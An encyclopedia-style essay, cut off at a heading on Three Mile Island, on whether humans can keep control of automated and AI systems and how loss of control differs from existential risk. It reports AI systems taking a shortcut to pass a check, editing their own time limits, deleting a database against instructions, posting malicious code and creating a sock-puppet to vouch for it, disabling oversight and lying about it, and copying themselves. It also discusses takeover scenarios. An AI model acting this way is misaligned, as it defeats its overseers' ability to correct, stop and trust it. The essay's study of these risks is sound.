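# Whether humans can keep control of increasingly complex automated systems: loss of control as distinct from existential risk

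## What it means to control an automated system

In the study of automation and artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. It may be small or large, brief or permanent. Many public warnings about AI concern only the most severe outcomes, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Researchers call the danger of such an outcome an existential risk. Loss of control also includes ordinary cases that don't threaten humanity, such as when a pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing, or a company comes to depend on accounting software that nobody on its staff can check any more.

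The question of how to control automated systems is older than AI. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and described control as the use of feedback to steer a system towards a goal. Engineers, managers and military planners have used versions of that idea since.

### The control loop

A controller senses the state of something, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, which informs its next decision. Suppose the occupants of an office want the temperature kept within two degrees of 20°C. A sensor measures the air, the thermostat compares the reading with the setting, the heater comes on or stays off, and the next reading shows the effect. Using that reading to decide what to do next makes the process a loop. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it would keep heating through a warm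 spell. The thermostat cannot change the target, which the occupants chose and can lower to 18°C tomorrow.

An aircraft on autopilot has two control loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the autopilot measures altitude, compares it with the selected altitude and moves the control surfaces many times a minute. In the slower outer loop, the pilot reads the instruments, judges whether the autopilot is doing what the flight needs, changes a setting or disconnects the autopilot if it isn't, and checks that the aircraft responds. Most of what the pilot knows about the inner loop comes through displays, so how well the pilot can supervise it depends on what those displays show.

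*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a safety analysis of AI developers, describes in general terms four places where such a loop can break. In a cockpit, for example, the pilot may see the true altitude but turn the wrong knob. A blocked probe may feed a false airspeed to a pilot who would otherwise have acted well. The pilot may press the disconnect button, but the signal never arrives. Or every part of the chain may work, but the aircraft has already stalled and does not respond to the controls. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the same engineering tradition to AI and stress that a system can leave its safe limits even when each component behaves as its makers intended.

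### Control, oversight and alignment

Writers on AI often conflate control, human oversight and alignment. Control is an ability people have. Human oversight is the work they do to keep it: monitoring an automated system, and correcting, overriding or stopping it when needed. Alignment is a property of the AI system, the match between what it pursues and what its developers or users intend.

An automated system can have either alignment or control without the other. An autopilot that flies exactly the intended route is aligned, but if its disconnect button has failed, the pilots cannot correct it. A thermostat with crossed wires is misaligned, because it heats a room that is already warm, but its owner can still unplug it. Good alignment reduces how often people need to step in but does not remove the need. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research,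 argue that systems could still malfunction even if the alignment problem were fully solved.

Human oversight takes several forms, which differ in the person's role in each action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when software proposes a payment and a bank employee releases it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The standard example is a pilot flying with the autopilot engaged. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the individual action, as when an airbag fires, because the crash would be over before anyone could approve it.

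These labels describe where a person sits in a process, which is a poor guide to how much control that person has. Engineers choose in advance the conditions under which an airbag fires, test it, and recall it if it proves faulty, so people keep a good deal of control over it even though it fires without anyone's approval. By contrast, a bank employee who releases every payment without reading it has very little control over the payments.

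### Setting goals and achieving them

Engineering definitions of control suit a heating system better than a school or a government, which has no controls to operate directly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from what people want rather than from the machine. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is any desired state of the world or set of such states. It must be plausibly attainable, which rules out travel faster than light. Achieving it must also require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise. An honest lottery player may win but cannot do so reliably, and therefore does not control the outcome.

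In this framework, an "entity" is whoever sets the goal, such as a person, firm or state. A "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach the goal, such as a thermostat or a fleet of lorries with their drivers. The function f(g, s) gives "yes" if system s can reliably achieve a plausible goal g, and "no" otherwise. A "yes" means a high chance of success, not certainty. An entity is in control of goal g if it has available some system s for which f(g, s) = yes. It is in control without qualification if every goal it sets, paired with the system it picks for that goal, gives a "yes". Control of a goal therefore does not imply control of its subgoals. For example, a delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver takes a corner.

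Chin and colleagues then ask what an entity needs, and find four requirements.

To have control, people must be able to set goals and change them. For example, a job seeker whose applications fail can apply elsewhere or retire early. If they couldn't revise the plan, they would have lost control of it, even if every application went out on time. AI can also interfere with how people set and change goals, for instance when governments rely on its recommendations in deciding whether to use force.

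The second requirement is a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. For the decision step, Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem published in 1970 by Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, which holds that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates. A supervisor who has perfect instruments but misunderstands how the machine works will still choose badly. The loop also fails if the right intervention comes at the wrong moment.

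A sound control loop can still fail if it lacks what Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough for the disturbances that arise. A heater that is strong enough for a mild winter fails in a blizzard, and a thermostat that read the temperature once a year would fail in any weather. Only usable capacity counts, so a powerful heater locked at half power is no better than a weaker one. The disturbances can also grow while the system stays the same. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. In such cases, people can lose control of the court or journal even though no AI has gained control of it.

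Finally, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. The delivery company needs its drivers' goals to fit its own only where the two overlap, so it doesn't matter if a driver also wants to learn the guitar. Air Canada lacked this fit when its chatbot issued discounts against company policy. But each rule that keeps a driver in line with the company also removes a response the driver might need when a road closes.

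No entity meets all four requirements completely, so control comes in degrees. Whether there is control also depends on who is meant to have it and over what.

The main weakness of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to context, and under their definition a firm that merely overestimates a software tool has lost some control. Watson and Brezovec (2025) object that nobody can control a social system from outside, only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions until the desired outcomes follow counts as control. That seems right where the outcomes follow reliably, which has to be established case by case.

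A harder problem is that their framework does not require people to have any control over the AI systems. A household might achieve all its goals through a machine that it could not stop, but only while the machine kept working as intended, and the household would have no remedy if that changed. For automated systems, it is safer to define control more fully, as people's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, including through machines that they can direct, correct and stop.

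### What effective oversight takes

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), look at the same matter from the position of the person doing the supervising. They drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, meaning AI systems that people give a goal and that take many steps towards it with software tools. Oversight of an agent works, they argue, under four conditions:

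- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret what the system does, including its intermediate steps and assumptions.
- **Control:** the user can direct the system's working, for example by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions. (This is narrower than control in the general sense.)
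- **Timely intervention:** the user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the system before errors compound.

The last condition depends on the other three. A pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh criticise OpenAI on this ground. When the company announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control, because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could stop it at any point. These features let users intervene but do not ensure that they know enough to do so.

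A laboratory case shows how observation of an automated system can fail even when its results look correct. Researchers gave an agent data on the movements of fruit flies and asked it to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent used only one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps.

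A limit gives users little control over an automated system if the system can rewrite it. In 2024, the company Sakana AI was testing a system for automating scientific research and had set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh report that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention and much less into knowledge and observation. This is partly, they say, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their evidence shows how oversight fails but cannot show how often. The laboratory reviews its agents' work after it is done, so the fly case is stronger evidence about knowledge and observation than about stopping an agent in time.

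Most of what Passi and Singh ask for belongs to the working loop in Chin and colleagues' scheme, seen from the point of view of one user with one system. Only Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still change the goal, which Passi and Singh mostly take as given.

### Official definitions of loss of control

Loss of control now appears in regulation and government planning, where its definition has practical effects. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) includes it among the risks that companies commit to assessing when they sign the code, which is a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, devotes a section to the subject. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman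 and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines the term for emergency planners, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it for researchers. These definitions differ on two points.

| Source | What has happened | Must control be hard to regain? | Must the AI act against people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes: extremely costly or impossible | Yes, in the scenarios its section examines |
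| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No, though most of the causes it lists are behaviours of the model |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Not stated | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control | Yes: no clear path to regaining it | No |

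The definitions differ enough on the first point to change what counts as an incident. Stix and colleagues consider a real case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU wording arguably covers this case, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The Safety Report's definition does not, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues used the report's 2025 edition, which contained the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and noted that this left unclear whether very difficult but possible recoveries counted. The 2026 edition resolves this in its main text by including recoveries that are extremely costly, although its glossary keeps the older phrase. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly"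 and "impossible" recoveries.

Older industries also use "loss of control" for events from which people often recover. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft departing from its intended flight path, and in the car industry a car swerving away from the course the driver intended.

The second difference is whether loss of control includes passive as well as active cases. In active loss, the system works against oversight, for example by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people stop exercising real oversight, perhaps because the system has usually been right or because checking it takes too long. The Safety Report covers only the active kind in its section on loss of control, and discusses over-reliance partly in a separate section on human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus covers both kinds, and adds that people might cause loss of control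 by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

A narrow definition makes sense for emergency planners, who must reserve their strongest measures for the worst events. Stix and colleagues also warn that loose usage could lead to false alarms and eventually to disbelief. But a definition that begins where recovery is already extremely costly leaves out the earlier stages, when people could most easily have kept control, and most of the cases observed so far. The broader definition includes both, but anyone who uses it also needs to state how severe a given loss is and how long it lasts.

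### The parts of control that can fail

Passi and Singh advise organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it. Their advice and the demands of the control loop suggest five things a supervisor can lack: understanding, attention, time, skill and authority. A pilot needs to understand what the autopilot is doing and why, be paying attention when it goes wrong, have enough time to act before the aircraft leaves its safe limits, and still have the skill to fly it by hand. The pilot also needs authority, which is the power to take over without waiting for permission. Authority is part of what lawyers and diplomats mean by "meaningful human control", the standard that a responsible person must understand a system and be able to change what it does, not merely be present while it runs.

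## How loss of control differs from existential risk

A pilot can lose control of an aircraft without endangering humanity. Cases like this support an argument that the core challenge of AI is oversight, and that extinction is a remote possibility that draws attention away from a problem people already have. People hand more and more decisions to automated systems, and even fairly limited software can leave them without control over those decisions.

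The argument combines two claims. One is that loss of control and existential risk are distinct, so either can occur without the other. The other is that oversight should take priority over preventing extinction. Someone can accept that the two risks are distinct and still think preventing extinction should come first. Similarly, infection and death are distinct, but doctors treat some infections urgently because they can kill.

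### Four combinations

Existential risk covers more than extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes to which AI might contribute: the death of every human, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its future, possibly while people still live in comfort.

An AI takeover would combine loss of control with existential risk. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described one in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. He said that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

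Most ordinary software involves neither loss of control nor existential risk. An office can correct its spam filter or switch it off, and little depends on it. But such software can still do serious harm. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give the example of facial recognition, which a government can use to track people and limit their freedom. The government still controls the software, and humanity's survival is not at stake.

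A trading failure shows loss of control without existential risk. On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital switched on new trading software, which flooded the stock market with unintended orders. Staff needed about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $400 million. Knight nearly went bankrupt, but the market kept operating. Even a general financial collapse would not by itself cause human extinction, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances. A permanent loss of control does not have to end in catastrophe either. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

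Deliberate misuse of an AI system can create an existential risk without its operators losing control of it. Suppose a group wants to kill as many people as possible and uses AI to help it develop a pathogen. The AI does what the group asks and would stop if told to. Under the definition that Chin and colleagues propose, control always depends on who is meant to have it, so the rest of humanity has lost control because it can no longer reliably achieve its goal of staying alive. But the group has not lost control of the AI system. Better oversight by the system's operators would not prevent the attack, since the operators are the attackers.

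The four cases support the claim that loss of control and existential risk are distinct. However, if humanity as a whole permanently lost control over its future, that would be an existential catastrophe by definition, even if nobody died. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes such outcomes, which range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Getting from an ordinary failure to extinction takes many steps. In the typical sequence Sienicki and Sienicki describe, a hazardous process has serious effects in the world, spreads widely, defeats attempts to intervene and becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, and then recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence, so proving that AI can cause serious disruption does not prove that it can cause extinction. Permanent disempowerment needs fewer steps and no disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI, and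 their influence shrinks until they have no realistic way to regain it.

### Passive and active loss of control

Christiano's lectures included an example of active loss of control, in which the system works against oversight. It came from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that an agent running on the AI model Claude posted malicious code to a public software platform, then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for it to the person in charge.

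Passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising real oversight, can reinforce itself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how each round of delegation slightly weakens the next round of oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a process in which AI systems begin with emails and administration, then run projects and departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for any human to manage. By then people have lost the skills they would need to take over again, and a government that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its own security. The AI systems in this account never resist anyone, but giving them up becomes more and more harmful, until nobody is willing to do it. Researchers call the large-scale version gradual disempowerment.

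Passive and active loss of control can each be small or large, and either can end in permanent disempowerment. They differ more in what would prevent them than in how severe they can be. Better staffing and training could keep a clinic from relying blindly on its diagnostic software, but would do little against a system that conceals its actions. The two can also combine, because people who have stopped checking a system are unlikely to notice if it starts working against them.

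Barrett and colleagues treat the speed of a loss of control as a further question. Some writers expect a decisive loss, an open and rapid takeover. Others expect an accumulative one, in which weaknesses build up until some event makes the whole system collapse. In that case, it may be impossible to say exactly when people lost control.

### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues place loss of control on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system and halting whatever it has set in motion. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which does not require standing the fallen ones up again.

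To find out what researchers have in mind when they write about loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and 12 of those had enough detail for an estimate of the economic cost. They then turned each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, near the estimates for human extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. It has three degrees.

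| Degree | What happens | Lower limit | Scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | None | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | About $1.4 billion | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The $1.4 billion limit comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

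Even in writing about the dangers of advanced AI, loss of control usually means something other than human extinction. Two-thirds of the detailed scenarios stop short of extinction. In one scenario classed as bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

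Stix and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that deviations should not count as loss of control. None of the 12 scenarios costs less than about $30 billion, but people who write about the dangers of future AI have little reason to describe small failures. The lower limit is also partly a matter of choice. Knight Capital's loss would count as a deviation because it would score about 59, just under the limit of 62. Yet the same government assessment set a limit of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and Knight lost several times that. Counting small losses and stating their size makes more sense for understanding how control fails.

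Stix and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their method. They lacked separate data on persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. As a result, their graph cannot show a harm that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but almost impossible to stop, such as an old computer virus.

### Malfunctions in aligned systems

Stix and colleagues argue that serious loss of control could happen without misalignment, which many researchers expect to be its cause. They begin with what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a disaster if something set it off. They compare this to a bomb that is fully assembled but not yet lit. They expect society to reach this state because companies and governments gain from giving capable systems more important work, and lose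 ground to competitors if they hold back.

Misalignment could trigger a loss of control, but so could what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, an error in a system whose goals are exactly what its developers intended. They give a harmless example from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. The string had rarely appeared in the training data, and no one had foreseen the error.

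Even if alignment were solved, the system would still have to work without a serious error for as long as it was in service. Developers usually discover such errors only when they happen, so nobody could prove in advance that none remained. Each new use or permission changes the conditions the system works under and creates another chance of failure. If each of 1,000 deployments had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

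This argument is persuasive for a power grid or a financial market, where one error can do great damage before anyone reacts, but much less persuasive for extinction. A malfunction usually makes a system worse at what it does. A system failing at random is unlikely to defeat a long series of determined attempts to stop it, whereas a misaligned system could pursue its goal competently throughout. The argument also assumes that society will accept the state of vulnerability. Stix and colleagues themselves regard avoiding that state as the most robust response, mainly by keeping AI systems out of critical uses and limiting what they can do there.

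### Hazard or harm

Safety engineers distinguish a loss, an outcome that people want to prevent, from a hazard, a state that can lead to one. A car with failed brakes is a hazard even on an empty road, but no loss follows if the driver coasts to a stop. Barrett and colleagues report that most writers on AI see loss of control as a hazard. It is a hazard whenever people's well-being depends on a system they can no longer direct, whether or not a loss follows.

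Barrett and colleagues contrast this with the view of Francesca Gomez, who regards losing control over an AI as a psychological harm that needs preventing whatever its other consequences. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* argues that as algorithms take over decisions such as whom to hire and who should get a loan, people will gradually lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, even though the world will not end.

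The choice between these views affects how much priority oversight deserves. If loss of control is only a hazard, its importance depends on how likely it is to cause losses and how large they would be, and the calculation has to include extinction, the largest loss. If loss of control is also a harm in itself, oversight matters even where no accident follows. That seems a weak reason to worry about a spam filter, whose owner loses nothing of value by not understanding it. It is a much stronger reason where people lose their say in how they live and who governs them. Christiano considers a takeover harmful in itself because it would end human self-determination even if everyone survived.

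### The case against putting extinction first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The dispute that followed intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) replied in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the greater worry was people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

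That reply goes back to the day the 2023 statement appeared. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and could do it sooner and more easily. They also suspected that rules against future rogue AI would strengthen the companies whose leaders were calling for those rules. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once, but if they thought the danger depended on some future scientific advance, harms already under way should come first.

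Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories thought the danger was still some way off. That was reasonable in 2023, but some leading figures now think the danger is close and accept much of what that implies. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their systems from theft. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would want to stop if everyone else did.

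Richards and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, argued in more detail that extinction was unlikely. They noted that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI does none of these on its own. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to power stations. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. They could also intervene at any move to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction.

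This argument against worrying about extinction relies on oversight. A checkpoint protects people only if they notice they have reached it, still have the power to refuse, and are willing to accept the consequences of refusing. Passive loss of control makes all three less likely. A country that depends on automated factories and weapons may pass a checkpoint without deciding to. So anyone convinced by Richards and colleagues' argument has good reason to care about oversight.

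They also compared the worry about extinction to Pascal's wager. In both, an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. They argued that regulators and researchers have limited attention, and that focusing on extinction may weaken work on known harms, whereas focusing on known harms does not weaken work on extinction. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might hinder a rogue AI, but it could also make models harder to inspect and help monopolies.

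The objection to Pascal's wager is sound when the probability is tiny, but many people who worry about extinction do not think its probability is tiny. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". A 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so the argument for concern does not need infinite stakes. It does depend on whether the estimate is any good, and there is no record of past cases to check it against.

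The warnings have clearly reached lawmakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace them to a speech in the European Parliament and to a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. This influence does not show that other work suffered from lost attention. The EU's Code of Practice names loss of control as one risk among several, so attention to extreme dangers has also helped put oversight into regulation.

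Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that highly capable misaligned systems would be dangerous, but advised policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent harms for the time being because general intelligence seemed remote. It said that progress appeared to be slowing and that there was no evidence that "glitchy" AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Advances in AI agents have since made that premise outdated. The commentary also said that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human ability, so its reasoning now supports earlier action.

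None of these critics argues that oversight should come first. Lazar and colleagues worry most about people who misuse AI and accumulate power, and Richards and colleagues also list surveillance, job losses and biased models. Human oversight helps with some of these problems, such as a biased model that a trained reviewer could correct, but not where the people in charge want the harm, as with the government that tracks its critics. So even if extinction receives too much attention, it does not follow that oversight deserves more.

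### One continuum

Russell sees ordinary loss of control and catastrophe as parts of the same process. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes his description of a gradual "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems can achieve their objectives whether or not people share them. The possible results range from cyberattacks on infrastructure to extinction. Russell adds that there is an earlier turning point, which is harder to see, when less time remains before that transition than researchers need to learn how to control such systems. Most of the people he talks to think this has already happened.

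Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, suggests a mechanism that could connect small and large failures. A capable system works out subgoals that help it reach the goal people have given it. Gaining control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal. So does staying in operation, because a switched-off system achieves nothing. Brookings quotes his judgement that the subgoal of survival creates "the most dangerous scenario". On this account, Sakana AI's system, which tried to extend its own time limit, would differ mainly in ability from a future system that prevented its own shutdown.

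Christiano's warning is the most urgent. In the first Toronto lecture he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that significantly slowed them down. His main concern is that AI will soon improve AI. If nobody slows down, he sees about a one-in-three chance of systems that far surpass humans within a year, and he expects people to lose control at some point during such rapid progress. Companies might then want to delay, but their security is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems or the methods behind them. He also doubts that companies would notice in time that things were going wrong.

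Christiano's figures are personal judgements, and experts still disagree widely. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, accepts that AI poses risks but rejects the idea of rebellious machines. Christiano's warning is more about takeover than extinction. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but in his account loss of control comes first and would be terrible even without those deaths. On the continuum view, oversight is therefore very important, because people must keep control to prevent the worst outcomes.

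### What AI could do in February 2026

Much of this disagreement is about what AI systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February 2026, names three conditions for a severe and active loss of control. AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must tend to use those capabilities against human control, and people must deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so.

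The report concluded that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of severe loss of control. It judged that they showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One had copied what it took to be its own code and parameters to a new server. But agents consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They also could not complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

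That judgement describes the systems of 2025 and the start of 2026. The report noted that the length of tasks that agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7 times in the ten months to December 2026. In July, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the report's finding that agents were weak is a poor guide to the present. Its account of the three conditions remains useful, because greater ability alone does not determine how often systems will act against people or what access people will give them.

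The report also found too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour of current systems would carry over to severe loss of control in future ones. This is the main uncertainty in the continuum view. If small and large failures share a cause, studying and preventing the small ones reduces the risk of catastrophe too. But lessons from pilots and clinicians may not apply if catastrophe would come only from systems far more capable than their supervisors. Hinton compared supervising such a system to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

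The case for giving priority to oversight does not depend on extinction being unlikely. Oversight prevents ordinary losses that already occur, and it protects the checkpoints that people who doubt extinction rely on. It would also help against a takeover if it works on systems that resist it. However, people who fear a takeover soon would spend the effort differently. A hospital may need a trained reviewer with time and authority, whereas Christiano wants secure laboratories and companies that can slow down. Neither approach would stop a group that deliberately uses an obedient AI system to kill.

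## Why complex systems are hard to supervise

Even an attentive, well-trained supervisor can lose control of a system that can go wrong in more ways than anyone can recognise or respond to. Ashby's law of requisite variety quantifies part of this difficulty by comparing the number of different disturbances a system can face with the number of different responses available to its supervisor.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

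Suppose a supervisor faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and each pairing leads to some outcome. Ashby assumed that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. There must then be at least D ÷ R different outcomes, however well the supervisor chooses.

For example, a control room might have 50 procedures for 1,000 possible faults, with operators assigning one procedure to each fault. That averages 20 faults per procedure, so at least one procedure must serve 20 or more. By Ashby's assumption, 20 faults handled by the same procedure lead to 20 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least 19 of the possible outcomes are not, even with perfect operators.

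One remedy is to add procedures. With 200 procedures the minimum falls to five outcomes, and with 1,000 it falls to one. But people have to learn those procedures and tell 1,000 faults apart under pressure. The other remedy is to let fewer faults reach the supervisor. If thicker pipes and automatic cut-offs absorb 900 of the faults, the minimum with the original 50 procedures is two outcomes.

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn include both remedies in one formula in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*:

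V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities. E is the set of outcomes, and K is the variety that buffers absorb before anyone has to respond. In base 2, the control room faces about 9.97 bits of disturbance and has 5.64 bits of response, which leaves 4.32 bits, or 20 outcomes. If buffers absorb nine faults in ten, K is 3.32, which leaves one bit, or two outcomes.

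Heylighen and Joslyn point out that a controller does not always need as much variety as the disturbances it faces. People often quote the law as though it did, but that stronger form ignores K. A bacterium has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet it usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

The law is also less restrictive where one response is safe for many different faults. Stopping a lift deals with most of what can go wrong with it. An aircraft in flight has no such response, and a nuclear reactor has only a partial one, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. The law does not measure how bad the outcomes are, and different outcomes can all be harmless, as with twenty slightly different room temperatures.

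### Perrow's normal accidents

Ashby's count treats each disturbance separately, but faults can also combine. A plant with 1,000 possible faults has 499,500 possible pairs of faults, and no training course could cover them all. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on such combinations. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that some accidents are "normal" for the systems in which they happen, meaning that they are bound to occur eventually, even if they are rare.

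Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. The first is interactive complexity: parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can show up as a puzzling change in the other. In what Perrow called a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle stops the line there and everyone can see why.

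The second property is tight coupling, which means that parts affect one another quickly and leave little slack in which to intervene. Steps must follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and a failed part can be replaced only if the designers provided a substitute.

Perrow placed industries on a grid according to these two properties. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, includes these examples:

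| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

In a nuclear plant, faults can combine in confusing ways and spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. A dam can also fail disastrously, but engineers can understand what happened. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but its staff have time to find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

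Such plants are also hard to organise. Because they are tightly coupled, they need central command: responses must be fast, and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system. But the plants are also complex, so the people closest to the equipment need discretion to act, as they are best placed to make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both, and found that risky systems tended to centralise too much.

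Perrow expected that adding safeguards to prevent failures would create new ones. Each safeguard is another part that can fail and another connection through which failures can interact. It may also encourage people to run the system harder. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

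### The accident at Three Mile Island

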